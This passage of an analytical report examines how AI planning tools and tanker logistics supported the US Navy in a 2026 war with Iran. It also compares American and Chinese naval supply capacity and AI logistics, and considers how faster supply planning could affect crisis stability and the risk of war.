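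The data already in Maven probably made the apps much faster to build. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied how similar software could help supply Army ammunition and plan air missions. It found that access to data was a bigger obstacle than writing the software, because many units keep information in slides and their own spreadsheets. A team that first had to collect such files from every port could hardly have built two useful apps a day.

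Maven also helped US forces find targets, which may have added to the supply problem. Media reports cited by CSET say it was key to the fast pace of strikes on Iran. By 11 March, US forces had hit 5,500 targets, more than 450 a day. Faster targeting uses up munitions faster, so the same software can increase demand for supplies while helping to deliver them.

### No published effect on deliveries

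Reed said in April that AI had helped "speed up the development of options and decisions". Transcom has reported how fast it built its tools and how quickly they produced summaries, but not whether more cargo arrived on time as a result.

Faster planning helps aircraft more than ships, and most supplies in the war went by sea. Suppose a port in Oman closes at noon, and staff have a new route by midnight without AI or by one o'clock with it. If the next tanker does not sail for two days, its fuel arrives at the same time either way. Even if the tanker could leave at once, the 11 hours saved would be less than a tenth of a six-day passage from Diego Garcia. But if a cargo aircraft is due to take off at two o'clock, having the new plan by one prevents a wasted flight.

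Aircraft carried urgent goods such as parts and some munitions. Transcom had flown more than 1,500 missions by the end of June, according to the inspector general, and at the peak it sent 30 to 40 a day directly into the region. These figures do not show how many missions were late, or how many more would have been late without the apps.

Transcom probably already has a daily count of late movements, because Samuelson said the morning summary includes one. Those counts from before and after each app went into use would be much more useful than the number of apps.

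The Air Force has at least claimed to have measured results for another AI tool. In *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (2026), Seck reports that a small special operations team used it to pass intelligence about Iranian threats to aircraft in two or three seconds instead of 20 to 30 minutes. The team's commander told senators that "we have data" showing it had saved many aircraft. He did not publish the data, and the tool warned crews of danger rather than planning supplies, but his claim was about the result that mattered, whether aircraft survived.

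### Tankers, access or software

The three possible explanations are that AI made the Navy adapt faster, that tankers and an allied island were mainly responsible, and that neither would have been enough alone.

The case for AI rests mainly on speed. In the first days of the war, ports closed, governments changed their rules and aircraft had to be rerouted, so a staff that understood the situation an hour earlier had more choices. Transcom could also share the same information with other commands, which would have reduced time spent arguing over whose figures were right. The tools therefore probably prevented some delays, especially in air transport.

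The order of events suggests that the software mattered less for the fleet's main supply route. American officials had asked to use Diego Garcia before Britain opened it on the second day of the war, when most of the 33 apps did not yet exist. Military Sealift Command had brought back this kind of refuelling from tankers in 2015. Maven was in use before the war and may have helped with earlier plans, but choosing a large, friendly island outside the range of most Iranian missiles did not require AI.

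The reported shortages also suggest that fuel supplies held up because there were tankers to carry fuel. The tankers did not carry food or other stores, and the complaints from the *Lincoln* were about basic supplies. If better information had been the main reason the fleet coped, it should have helped with food as well as fuel. This evidence is weak because the Navy disputes the food shortages, and nobody has said whether Transcom's tools covered the ships' stores.

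Hein and Stone did not credit AI when they explained the rotation to reporters. Fifth Fleet has had an optimisation program for its supply ships since 2013, and its schedulers may have used it for the rotation. That would be evidence for planning software, but not for the new AI tools. Experienced people could also have planned the rotation by hand, since it involved only a few tankers.

Supplying the fleet required both ships and a plan, but planning doesn't require AI. The US Navy supplied fleets far from home long before either Maven or Transcom existed. Most likely, tankers and British permission kept the fleet supplied, while AI saved staff time and made some deliveries, mostly by air, more reliable.

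### Evidence that could settle it

An exercise could distinguish between the three explanations. The Navy could give the real messages from the first two weeks of March to two staffs who had not served in the war. One staff would have all the tankers but none of the AI tools, and the other would have the tools but no consolidation tankers. Referees would count the days on which a ship fell below half its fuel capacity.

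| Explanation | Tankers without the AI tools | AI tools without the tankers |
|---|---|---|
| AI did most of the work | Many shortages | Few shortages |
| Tankers and access did most of the work | Few shortages | Many shortages |
| Both were needed | Many shortages | Many shortages |

A third staff with both would give a baseline. The result in the second row seems most likely, because without tankers the oilers would have to sail to Diego Garcia themselves. Closing the island for a month in another run could show how much depended on Britain's decision.

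Records from the war would also help. Tanker logs show how long each ship waited for an oiler, and so how much time better scheduling could have saved. The time stamps on orders issued after each port closure would show how long the staff took to choose a new route and when the first cargo arrived by that route.

Comparing deliveries in March and May would be a misleading test of Transcom's apps, because Iran was firing at bases in March and a ceasefire was in place by late April. Deliveries would probably have become more punctual even without the apps. A better test would compare routes that faced similar threats, some before their planners had a given app and some after. The return to fighting later in the year offers another check, although by then the staff also had months of practice.

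### Why the Pacific would be different

The tankers in the Iran war met the oilers away from the main danger, but in a war with China the fleet could not count on safe waters behind it. Altman and Trevithick point out that in the Pacific, ports much further away and ships across a huge area would be under threat. The calculation with two tankers assumes that both survive. If an enemy sank one, the fleet would have no fuel deliveries for about two weeks while the other went to refill.

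Iran has nevertheless shown how an enemy can threaten a distant supply system. General Ali Abdollahi, the head of Iran's armed forces, said in November that American forces would stay within range even if they moved to more distant bases. CBS News reports that the United States is also investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattacks on commercial tankers. Chartered tankers have civilian owners and crews, who might refuse to sail after losses, as the company that supplied Russia's fleet with coal did in 1905.

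The United States also had help that would be scarce in a Pacific war. Central Command drew fuel from Indo-Pacific Command, which would need that fuel itself in a war with China. The Navy moved the *George Washington* from the western Pacific to the Middle East, and had no carrier in the western Pacific for three weeks in November. A navy fighting in the western Pacific would have to take ships from other regions, leaving those regions with less protection.

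The Navy has kept about two carriers near Iran for nine months, including a long ceasefire. A Pacific war might also involve several times as many warships, all using up missiles. Thomas Trask, a retired Air Force general, told Mishra that US munitions stocks were already at their lowest in decades, although not about to run out. The Iran war has left fewer munitions for any conflict that follows soon.

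Transcom's tools also relied on working connections to commands around the world, which a stronger enemy would try to cut.

But the Iran war may also make AI look less useful than it would be in the Pacific. Planners had few options with one main island, two carrier groups and a few tankers. In a Pacific war, if a dozen ports were opening and closing and eight groups needed the same tankers, a staff could easily miss the best plan, and losing a day could leave warships short of fuel. Software would help more there, provided that enough ships, fuel and open ports remained to make a better plan possible.

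## Comparing the gain for the United States, China and other naval powers

How much a navy gains from planning software depends on the ships, ports and crews it has. The United States has the largest supply network of any navy and has used it in war. China has fewer supply ships and almost no overseas bases, but its shipyards can add to its fleet much faster. Both countries are adding AI to their military logistics.

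### American and Chinese supply ships

The US Navy has almost twice as many supply ships as China, and roughly three times the tonnage. Military Sealift Command's *MSC Ship Repair Industry Days* (2025) lists 17 oilers, 14 dry cargo and ammunition ships and two fast combat support ships, for a total of 33, although another slide gives 31. For China, Naval News' *Chinese Navy Inducts Additional Type 903 Fleet Replenishment Ships* lists at least 14 medium-sized Type 903s, including some not yet in service in March 2026, plus two larger Type 901s and one older ship. Khanna's *The PLA Navy Launches Its Largest Replenishment Vessel* (2026) gives a range of 14 to 16 Type 903s.

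| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Supply ships for warships at sea | 31–33 | 17–19 |
| Usual size, fully loaded | Over 40,000 tons | 20,500–23,400 tons |
| Next additions | Seven oilers planned for 2027–31 | One ship of over 80,000 tons |
| Main support abroad | Allied ports in Europe, Asia and the Gulf | Djibouti and Ream, in Cambodia |
| Merchant ships in international trade | About 80 | About 5,500 |
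| Distant operations | Several wars | Patrols off Somalia since 2008 |

The large new Chinese ship is about 270 metres long, compared with 227 metres for the newest American oilers. According to *China launches large replenishment vessel* (Rahmat, 2026), satellite images show that the shipyard near Guangzhou launched it between 9 and 12 July 2026. Khanna expected it to enter service by the end of the year. It would add about a sixth to the total tonnage of China's supply ships, but it could supply ships in only one place at a time.

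China needs a ship this size partly because all three of its aircraft carriers need fuel for their own engines as well as for their aircraft. Trevithick (2026) notes in *China Is Building A Monster Supply Ship For Its Carrier Groups* that the next carrier may be nuclear-powered. Khanna thinks a nuclear carrier fleet would have less use for such large supply ships. It would still need them for jet fuel.

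American plans are slower. Three older oilers leave service in 2026, according to Seapower's *Navy Announces 13 Fiscal 2026 Ship Retirements*. The Navy also wants 13 smaller oilers that could work closer to an enemy, but it has put off buying the first until the 2028 budget year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Light Replenishment Oiler (TAOL) Program* (2025). The first three had an estimated price of $453 million each, more than half the cost of a full-sized oiler.

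American supply ships also have more to do than China's. About 100 of the US Navy's 291 battle force ships are deployed on any day, according to Caudle. If 60 per cent of the supply ships are available, each available ship must support five deployed ships. China keeps most of its warships near home, where they can get much of this support in port.

### Ports that other governments control

Military Sealift Command runs its ship repairs from six hubs. San Diego and Guam are on American soil. The other four are in Naples, Singapore, Yokohama and Manama, where Iran destroyed much of the US base in 2026. In the 2025 budget year, the command spent $271 million, or 31 per cent of its repair money, in foreign countries. South Korea and Japan received 45 per cent of that, and both would be close to the fighting in a war with China.

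All these arrangements depend on the host government, as the use of Diego Garcia did. Allies can also withhold ships. Brookings' *A sinking feeling* (2026) reports that key allies turned down American requests for military help in the Strait of Hormuz. Britain and France proposed a joint effort there, to begin only once Iran no longer threatened shipping.

Many allied ports protect a navy only if their governments decide independently whether to keep them open. Suppose three ports each have an 80 per cent chance of staying open. If the decisions are unrelated, the chance that at least one stays open is 99 per cent. If all three governments react to the same event in the same way, that chance is only 80 per cent. Planning software that treats the ports as independent would then overstate how safe the plan is.

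China has far fewer ports to lose. Khanna names Djibouti and Ream as the only bases abroad that it could use for replenishment. Djibouti is roughly 5,000 nautical miles from China's southern naval bases, so a supply ship that had to go home to reload would spend about 28 days on the round trip at 15 knots. Reloading at Djibouti saves much of that time in peacetime, but in a war with the United States, China would probably lose the use of the base quickly because an American base is only a few miles away.

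### Merchant ships, shipyards and crews

The merchant-fleet figures in the table come from US senators who proposed a shipbuilding law in 2024, and cover American-flagged and Chinese ships in international trade. China has already used commercial vessels to refuel warships. Khanna warns that if it does this routinely, other countries may start requiring those vessels to give the same notice and undergo the same inspections as warships.

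The United States could get more merchant ships in a war in two ways. It keeps 44 cargo ships in reserve, down from 102 in 1994, and can activate them within five days, according to an essay by Seth Cropsey and Barna Peterfi for the Hoover Institution. The reserve ships mostly carry army equipment and can't refuel a destroyer. Cropsey and Peterfi also want the government to be able to requisition American-owned ships that sail under foreign flags, which could add many more tankers if their crews agreed to sail into a war.

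China's greatest advantage is in building ships. Brookings says China is the world's largest commercial shipbuilder and has the largest navy by number of ships. According to a US Navy intelligence slide from about 2023, which Trevithick discusses, China has some 200 times the shipbuilding capacity of the United States. Most of that capacity is used for merchant ships, but the yard that built the giant supply ship also makes oil tankers, so the same skills apply to both. In a long war, China could replace lost supply ships much sooner than the United States could.

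The US Navy's shipbuilding budget has doubled over two decades, but its fleet is no larger than in 2003, according to gCaptain's *U.S. Navy Unveils $65.8 Billion Shipbuilding Push to Launch Trump's Golden Fleet*. The Navy proposes that allies build supply ships when American yards cannot (The Washington Times, 2026). Its 2027 budget request also includes consolidation tankers, according to Janes. These may be the quickest useful addition, since the Iran war showed their value.

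New ships will not help much without crews. In May 2026, Military Sealift Command's shortfall of mariners was equal to the crews of about 20 oilers, before allowing for leave. China does not publish comparable figures for its supply ships. RAND researchers have identified a different weakness there, the lack of a professional maintenance force.

### What China has learned far from home

China has kept warships off Somalia since 2008 to protect shipping from pirates, and a Type 903 nearly always goes with them. Naval News puts each rotation at four to six months, which implies 36 to 54 rotations over 18 years. Crews have therefore had a lot of practice refuelling at sea, buying supplies in foreign ports and keeping machinery running on long voyages. The patrols probably also put a heavy strain on the nine Type 903s China had before the latest batch, according to Naval News' *Reviewing The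 Chinese Navy In 2025*.

The Chinese escort groups off Somalia are small, usually two warships and a supply ship, and nobody has attacked their supply ships. At American planning rates, two destroyers burn about a twelfth of the fuel that three carrier groups do. Chinese task groups have since sailed around Australia and into the South Pacific with a single supply ship of the same type, which is harder but much less demanding than a war. Brookings judges that the Chinese navy would struggle to escort merchant ships on a large scale for long, despite its practice off Somalia.

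Training is becoming more demanding. *Comprehensive Replenishment Ship Conducts Combat Support Training* (Liu, 2026) describes a November 2026 exercise for operations in distant seas, which included the new supply ship *Wulunguhu*, as high-intensity. This short item from the Chinese military's own news service gives no figures for how much the ship delivered or how quickly.

### AI in Chinese military logistics

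China set up its Joint Logistic Support Force in 2016 to supply all its armed services through one network. Defense One's *Inside China's nascent, AI-powered military logistics system* (2025) describes how the force is adding sensors, shared stock records, planning software and delivery drones. The table separates what units have used from what they have only proposed or requested.

| Project | Status | Where |
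|---|---|---|
| Shared warehouses with tagged items | Prototypes made nearly 80,000 loans by late 2024 | Land bases |
| "Xueyu" app for ordering supplies | Units in the field have used it | Tibet |
| Sensors that track fuel stocks | China is installing them over five years | Depots |
| Warehouse system with stock warnings | A brigade used it in an exercise | Army depot |
| Forecasts of aircraft fuel needs | Researchers have proposed them | Airfields |
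| Humanoid robots for repairs | Researchers have proposed them | The battlefield |
| Language models from Chinese companies | The military has asked suppliers to install them | Various |

Unlike the US Fifth Fleet's planner, none of these projects is known to schedule supply ships at sea. Some are useful without being AI. For example, the Takshashila Institution (2026) says the brigade's warehouse system finds an item with one click and warns when stocks run low, but a good database could do both.

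*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest study of Chinese military thinking on AI. It reviews more than 100 articles from 16 journals and newspapers linked to the Chinese military. Local army, navy and air force units say they are using AI to manage warehouses. Researchers also want to forecast when lorries will reach a port, how long equipment will last and what each unit will need next. Wang and colleagues warn that journal articles may not reflect what the armed forces do.

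Some of the Chinese researchers are doubtful. Tang Xueqin and co-authors at the support force's engineering university write that the reliability of AI algorithms is one of the problems still preventing the use of AI to allocate supplies in battle. Others complain of too little real-world data.

Procurement documents show that China's military is spending money on AI as well as writing about it. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests to suppliers from 2023 and 2024, mainly for command, surveillance and targeting. These requests show only what an office wants. CSET has also collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts, which are better evidence because the military had chosen a supplier. Even a signed contract does not show that the product arrived, worked or made deliveries faster.

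### Depending on private companies

Both countries rely on private firms for the software and much of the transport. JD Logistics, part of a large Chinese online retailer, said in 2021 that it handled more than 60 per cent of orders on the Chinese military's online purchasing site. China's air force signed agreements with several delivery companies in 2017, and their lorries and warehouses give it access to far more capacity than it owns. The Strategist's *China's military AI logistics* (2026) contrasts this with the American preference for military-controlled supply chains near the front. The difference is smaller at sea, because the US Navy depends on chartered tankers.

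Chinese companies have little freedom to refuse the government, but an enemy could attack their networks. The Strategist's *Good in principle, but China's new military AI logistics are themselves targets* (2026) warns that an intruder could corrupt delivery schedules through civilian software. If a commercial port system fails, the military units that share it may also lose track of their supplies.

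American companies can set conditions on the use of their AI models, and a dispute over those conditions can cut off a supplier. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). The majority accepted that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk, but a California court had found a parallel designation unconstitutional (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026).

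The same thing could happen to a logistics tool, although the case was not about supply ships. A navy can protect itself by keeping its data in a format that another company's software can read and by making sure its schedulers can still work without the tool.

### Britain, France, Japan, India and Russia

The other large navies have far fewer supply ships, and each is limited mainly by a different factor. The ship counts here are approximate and date from 2025.

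Britain has four modern tankers built in South Korea. Its only ship designed to carry ammunition and dry stores was out of service, with three replacements on order, and Britain was also short of civilian crews. Software can't supply the missing ships or crews. Britain has more ports available to it than most navies because of its territories and access agreements in places such as Gibraltar, Cyprus and Oman.

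France received the first of four new supply ships in 2023. It has ports in its territories in the Indian and Pacific Oceans, including Réunion and New Caledonia, where its ships can load without asking another government. But it has so few supply ships that one long repair would affect the fleet more than any improvement in scheduling.

Japan has five supply ships and considerable experience, having refuelled allied warships in the Indian Ocean for most of the period from 2001 to 2010. It has also had a small base in Djibouti since 2011. In a war over Taiwan, it would fight close to its own ports and could also supply American ships from them, if its government agreed and the ports survived.

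India has about four fleet tankers and ordered five large supply ships from an Indian yard in 2023. Its advantage in the Indian Ocean is that its warships can return to home ports, while Chinese warships there are thousands of miles from theirs.

Russia is the weakest of the five at supplying surface ships far from home. Most of its naval tankers are old or small, and Turkey has restricted warships' passage between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean since 2022. Brookings considers the main Russian threat to be underwater. Nuclear submarines do not need oilers, so better oiler schedules would do little for them.

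### The same saving in two different fleets

A 10 per cent saving in supply-ship time gives any fleet the same percentage gain, but the amount of extra fuel delivered differs. Suppose one navy owns 20 oilers and loads them 2,200 nautical miles from its warships, while another owns five and loads them 700 nautical miles away. Each oiler carries 150,000 barrels, sails at 15 knots and spends eight days a trip loading, transferring and waiting. If 60 per cent of the oilers are available, the first navy has 12 making supply trips and the second has three.

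| Change | 20 oilers, base 2,200 miles away | Five oilers, base 700 miles away |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89,000 barrels a day | 37,900 barrels a day |
| Each trip takes 10% less time | +9,900 (11%) | +4,200 (11%) |
| The navy adds two oilers | +8,900 (10%) | +15,100 (40%) |
| The nearest usable base is 1,500 miles further away | −26,000 (−29%) | −15,600 (−41%) |

At peacetime rates, the larger navy's saving would fuel nearly two more carrier strike groups, and the smaller navy's would fuel almost one. The larger fleet still delivers 2.35 times as much fuel as the smaller one, but its lead grows from about 51,000 barrels a day to 57,000.

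The software is worth slightly more to the larger navy than two more ships, but to the smaller navy the ships are worth more than three times as much as the software. For both navies, losing a base outweighs the saving from the software. If they lost their bases, the software would recover only about a quarter of what the larger navy lost and a sixth of what the smaller one lost.

The saving would also be harder for the distant fleet to achieve. To shorten each trip by a tenth, it has to cut two of its eight days in port and at transfers, while the nearer fleet has to cut only 1.2 days. If both cut two days, deliveries would rise by 11 per cent in the distant fleet and 20 per cent in the nearer one.

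### Does the largest network gain most?

The US military is the most optimistic about its own position. The US Army's *Smart Logistics* argues that AI can help American and allied forces correct weaknesses in supply and prepare to defeat China. The Army's *AI-Driven Sustainment in Contested Logistics* says AI models will predict consumption so that planners can place stocks in advance. Neither article compares the American gain with China's, but if they are right, the country with the most ships and ports should have the most to improve.

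A large network gives software more choices to search. Three supply ships that can each load at either of two ports have eight possible assignments, which a person can check. Twelve ships that can each load at any of six ports have more than two billion. A large network gains from this only if it has ships with time to spare, accurate records and ports that stay open.

Fifth Fleet's peacetime deliveries and Morse's model both suggest that American supply ships have time to spare. But Cribbs found little gain from Fifth Fleet's planner, and the Navy already struggles to crew the ships it owns. At least while its ports are safe, the United States probably gains more than any other naval power in barrels of fuel delivered, though not necessarily the largest percentage increase.

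### Can software replace experience?

The Chinese military hopes AI and commercial technology will let it leap ahead and narrow the gap with the United States, according to the first of The Strategist's two articles. Wang and colleagues quote Fu Wanjuan, a professor at China's National University of Defense Technology, who wants AI to go further and create "a new generational gap" with the armed forces of developed countries.

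AI planning could help a newcomer more than an experienced navy if inexperience mainly causes bad schedules. Suppose a newcomer's oilers wait four days on each trip, an experienced navy's wait two, and both spend six more days loading and transferring fuel. If software cuts both waits to one day, deliveries per ship from a base 2,200 miles away rise by 16 per cent for the newcomer and 5 per cent for the experienced navy, which makes them equal. Nobody has published how long Chinese supply ships wait.

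However, much of the experience needed at sea is in hands-on work rather than scheduling. Crews need practice to refuel ships under way, and engineers have to repair pumps with whatever is on board. China has been building these skills for 18 years without AI, so it is less of a newcomer than the argument assumes. It hopes robots can do some repairs, but so far this is only an idea discussed in journals.

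China last fought a war in 1979, so it also has no recent wartime supply data for software to learn from. The second Strategist article adds that most major Chinese exercises still assume good communications and access to civilian support. A forecast based on peacetime patrols may predict the need for food and engine parts well but be badly wrong about fuel and missiles in a battle. Software could therefore help China catch up more in routine operations, where it has the data, than in a distant war.

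### If both sides gain

The Chinese researchers in Wang and colleagues' review expect their rivals to adopt AI too, and some warn of an arms race. If both sides get similar supply software at about the same time and save similar percentages, the natural result is an unchanged balance, though the researchers don't claim this themselves.

Both the United States and China seem able to obtain the tools. The Chinese military wants to install language models from leading Chinese companies, according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. The article favours restricting China's supply of advanced chips. That might slow some military AI, but it would probably not stop China from scheduling oilers well, because the underlying mathematics has been public for decades.

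A lead in this kind of software is therefore likely to be temporary. If one navy saved 10 per cent two years before its rival did, it would have an advantage for those two years, and then the old ratio would return. The ratio could change, however, if the two navies have different shortages. If the US Navy has idle oilers but no crews for them, while China has crews but too few oilers, the same program will help them by different amounts. For peacetime operations, the best guess is still that both sides gain about equally, because no public evidence shows either saving a much larger percentage than the other.

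### The advantage of fighting near home

Attacks on supply are the strongest reason to expect a shift. Cropsey and Peterfi argue that China would fight in its own region and try to keep the United States out by destroying its supplies and bases. Their argument does not depend on AI, but AI that found supply ships sooner would make this strategy more effective, and the side that depends on a few oilers far from home would suffer most.

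For that to happen, China would have to identify an oiler and hit it before it moved away. Wang and colleagues consider existing AI well suited to identifying and classifying targets, but less reliable for deciding what to do in a confused battle. The Chinese military has asked suppliers for systems that track ships, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. The public record does not show how well any of these systems finds an oiler that is trying to hide at sea.

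A few successful attacks on oilers would cancel the gain from better scheduling. In the example, scheduling software lets the larger navy's 12 working oilers deliver 11 per cent more fuel. Losing one oiler would erase most of that gain, and losing a second would leave the fleet with less fuel than it had before the software. Replacing the ships would take years.

A defender's supplies are vulnerable too. The United States could use AI to find Chinese ports, rail junctions and data centres, although most are fixed and easy to find without it. China could still move supplies along many roads and railways on its own territory, while an American fleet must get nearly all of its supplies by sea. AI is therefore more likely, on balance, to help China in the waters around Taiwan, if China's ship-tracking systems work.

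In the Indian Ocean, China would probably be at a disadvantage instead. It would have a few supply ships thousands of miles from home, while India could search for them from its own coast and the United States from Diego Garcia. The same improvement in finding ships could make it harder for the US Navy to fight near China and for the Chinese navy to fight elsewhere.

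## Judging the effect on the risk of war

A navy that can prepare faster or stay deployed longer gives its government new options and may worry rival governments. A planning change affects the risk of war only if it leads a leader to decide differently, for example by striking early, sending a fleet or refusing a compromise. Some of these effects make war more likely and others less likely. The largest danger is probably how a rival interprets faster preparations, since better schedules deliver only modest amounts of extra fuel.

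### When it pays to strike first

Crisis stability is the degree to which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. Thomas Schelling, an American economist, gave the example of a householder who takes a gun downstairs and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot because he fears the other is about to. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) examines whether two rational players could reach war this way, with each side's fear of the other's fear multiplying a small initial chance of attack.

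A small example shows how supply enters the calculation. Two navies face each other, and neither loses anything if neither attacks. A navy that strikes alone loses 20 points, a navy that suffers a surprise attack loses 60, and each loses 40 if both strike at once. If p is the chance that the other side will attack:

expected loss from waiting = 60 × p

expected loss from striking = 20 × (1 − p) + 40 × p

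Striking is the better choice when p is above 50 per cent. Only the navy's losses in a surprise attack vary in the table.

| How the navy gets its fuel | Loss if surprised | Chance of attack above which striking is better |
|---|---|---|
| Through a few ports | 60 | 50% |
| Through one port | 100 | 25% |
| Through many scattered ports | 45 | 80% |

Relying on one port also gives the rival more reason to strike. If hitting that port cuts the rival's loss from striking alone to 10 points, its threshold falls from 50 per cent to 33. Each staff can estimate the other's threshold, so each has reason to raise its estimate of p, which is the multiplier that Schelling described.

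An optimiser that minimises sailing time will tend to send most supplies through the nearest large port, which can make that port a tempting target unless someone limits how much may pass through one place. Iran's strikes on Bahrain in 2026 hit such a hub, although the United States and Israel had attacked Iran first. Brookings' *The end of the American way of war?* (2026) notes that Iran also hit fuel and munitions stores, and that some of the scarce US aircraft it damaged were parked in the open in predictable places.

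Planners can use the same software to spread supplies out. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling wanted forces that could survive an attack and did not have to be used at the first alarm. He was writing about nuclear weapons, but a fleet with six places to refuel can also wait before acting. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, he noted that concern about surprise attack can reverse the usual disarmament argument for fewer missiles on each side. Even if a rival objects to extra depots, they may likewise make a crisis safer.

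### Warning time

Warning time is the interval between the first visible preparations for an attack and the attack. A defender has to use it to notice the preparations and then agree on a response:

margin = preparation time − detection time − time for a political response

Suppose an attacker needs 20 days to prepare, and the defender needs five days to detect the preparations and its government another ten to respond. The defender has five days to spare. If the attacker cuts its preparations to 12 days, the defender is three days too late.

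| Case | Preparation | Detection | Response | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 days | 5 days | 10 days | +5 days |
| Attacker prepares faster | 12 | 5 | 10 | −3 |
| Defender also detects faster | 12 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Routine deliveries hide the first four days | 12 | 9 | 10 | −7 |
| Attacker saves only three days | 17 | 5 | 10 | +2 |

Planning software alone is unlikely to save eight days. Staff do most of their planning out of sight, so cutting it from four days to an hour lets the attacker begin sooner but doesn't shorten the visible part. The ships still have to load, and a voyage of 2,200 nautical miles still takes six days at 15 knots. The software could reduce delays from crowded piers and badly loaded cargo, which makes the last row more believable than the second. To get down to 12 days, the attacker would probably also need stocks near the front before the crisis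 began.

A defender that fears a deficit has some dangerous remedies. It could keep its forces on permanent alert or let commanders respond without asking permission. It could also cut its political discussion from ten days to seven. That would remove the three-day deficit, but the defender might have learned in those three days that the alarm was false.

Faster preparation can also help diplomacy. A government that needs 12 days to prepare instead of 20 can negotiate for eight more days before it has to start moving ships. Its rival may not find this reassuring, because it can't see that the government has decided to wait.

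### Reading another navy's stockpiles

The same shipment of fuel can support an exercise, a patrol or an invasion, so analysts look for supplies that only a war would require. They can pick the wrong ones. In the early 1980s, the KGB's RYAN programme tried to detect preparations for a Western nuclear attack. It asked KGB officers in London to report the price paid to blood donors, but donors in Britain are not paid.

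In January 2022, US officials reported that Russia had moved blood supplies to its forces near Ukraine, a useful clue to the invasion that followed in February. Several European governments still doubted that Russia would invade, so earlier detection would not necessarily have brought an earlier response.

Software could track far more shipments than the KGB did. But real preparations for war are rare, so most of the software's alarms would be false, as with failure prediction on ships. A minister told only that the system is "90 per cent accurate" could badly overestimate the danger when it raises an alarm.

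The randomised deliveries that General Reed favours would make real preparations even harder to pick out. A sudden rise in shipments stands out against a regular schedule. If a navy varies its deliveries and sends supplies forward before anyone asks for them, its routine weeks may resemble preparations for war, and analysts may mistake a real build-up for routine activity.

Better information can also prevent a needless mobilisation. Extra fuel at one port looks less threatening if a typhoon has closed the next port, the ammunition ships are still empty and the hospital ship is in dry dock. A program that brings these facts together could reassure a military staff that had seen only the fuel, but only if it showed the evidence against an attack as prominently as the evidence for one.

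### Cheaper operations and confident plans

James Fearon argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that because war is costly, there is normally some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Suppose two governments dispute something worth 100 points, and the first has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war that would cost each side 10. The first government can expect 60 − 10 = 50 points from fighting, and its rival can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Any settlement that gives the first government between 50 and 70 points is better for both than war.

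If planning software cuts the first government's cost of war from 10 points to 5, that government will demand at least 55 points. A settlement is still possible, but the government has less reason to avoid a fight and may threaten force in disputes it would once have ignored. So far, the fuel savings from planning software look too small to have this effect. Tired crews and overdue repairs probably restrain leaders more than fuel costs do, and software has done little to remove either.

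Overconfidence is a bigger danger. If the first government believes it has an 85 per cent chance of winning, it will refuse anything below 75 points. Its rival still thinks the figure is 60 per cent and will concede at most 70 points. They may then fight even though some settlement would leave both better off.

A supply plan that looks precise can lead commanders to overestimate a campaign's chance of success. If a campaign depends on ten deliveries and each has a 95 per cent chance of arriving on time, the chance that all ten do is only about 60 per cent, if delays are unrelated. A screen that marked each delivery with a green symbol would hide this. The staff could instead show how many of 1,000 simulated campaigns ran short of supplies, and which assumptions led to the shortages.

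Fearon also argues that governments have private information about their own strength and reasons to exaggerate it. A government can prove its fleet's endurance by keeping it on station for months, but not by making a speech. This may deter a rival that hoped to wait until the fleet ran out of fuel. The government's own leaders also face less pressure to use the fleet early than they would if it had to leave within three weeks.

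Sending a fleet shows a government's determination partly because it is expensive. Cheaper deployments are therefore weaker signals, because they make it easier to bluff.

### How attacks on supply could spread a war

A distant fleet depends on foreign ports and civilian ships, so an enemy that attacks its supplies may hit countries that are not fighting. Iran struck more than 200 targets in seven countries in 2026, according to Brookings, and a drone hit a British base in Cyprus. Neda Bolourchi, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, reports that only four crude oil tankers passed through the Strait of Hormuz on 1 March, down from 24 a day in January. Any country that bought Gulf oil therefore had a stake in the war.

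Such attacks may push some governments to join the fighting and others to close their bases to avoid the next attack. Brookings notes that several Gulf and European allies publicly restricted American use of their bases during the Iran war.

Spreading supplies across several countries therefore carries a political risk. Suppose a navy uses one foreign port, which has a 10 per cent chance of being attacked. If the navy instead divides its stocks among six countries, with one port in each, and the chance falls to 4 per cent for each port, the chance that at least one country is attacked rises to 22 per cent, assuming the risks are unrelated. The enemy gains less from each strike, but more governments may have to decide whether to fight. A planner could reduce this risk by using more ports within each friendly country, or by refuelling more ships at sea.

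A supply campaign could also threaten nuclear weapons by accident. The political scientist Barry Posen argued in *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991) that a conventional war could unintentionally endanger an opponent's nuclear forces. For example, NATO ships hunting Soviet attack submarines in northern waters might have sunk submarines that carried nuclear missiles. Soviet leaders could have taken this for the start of a nuclear war.

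Something similar could happen off southern China, where China bases ballistic missile submarines on the island of Hainan. If better supply let American submarine-hunters stay nearby for longer, China might worry more about losing those submarines. An attack on a Chinese naval depot could have the same effect if the depot also served the missile submarines. A planning program would not avoid such targets unless someone had marked them off limits.

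### The mobilisations of 1914

The start of the First World War is the classic case of a supply timetable shaping a political decision. European armies needed railways to collect their reservists and take them to the frontier. Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation* (2026) reprints a passage from Schelling's *Arms and Influence* that describes this mobilization as "hard to stop" once it had started and, worse, "dangerous to stop". A country that paused halfway could be unready for war when its enemy was ready.

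Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July 1914. The Tsar considered mobilising only against Austria-Hungary, but Russia's generals warned that this would disrupt the general mobilisation they had planned. He ordered general mobilisation on 30 July. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia was ready. Its plan also required troops to seize Liège, a Belgian fortress and railway junction, within days of mobilising. Germany mobilised and declared war on Russia on 1 August.

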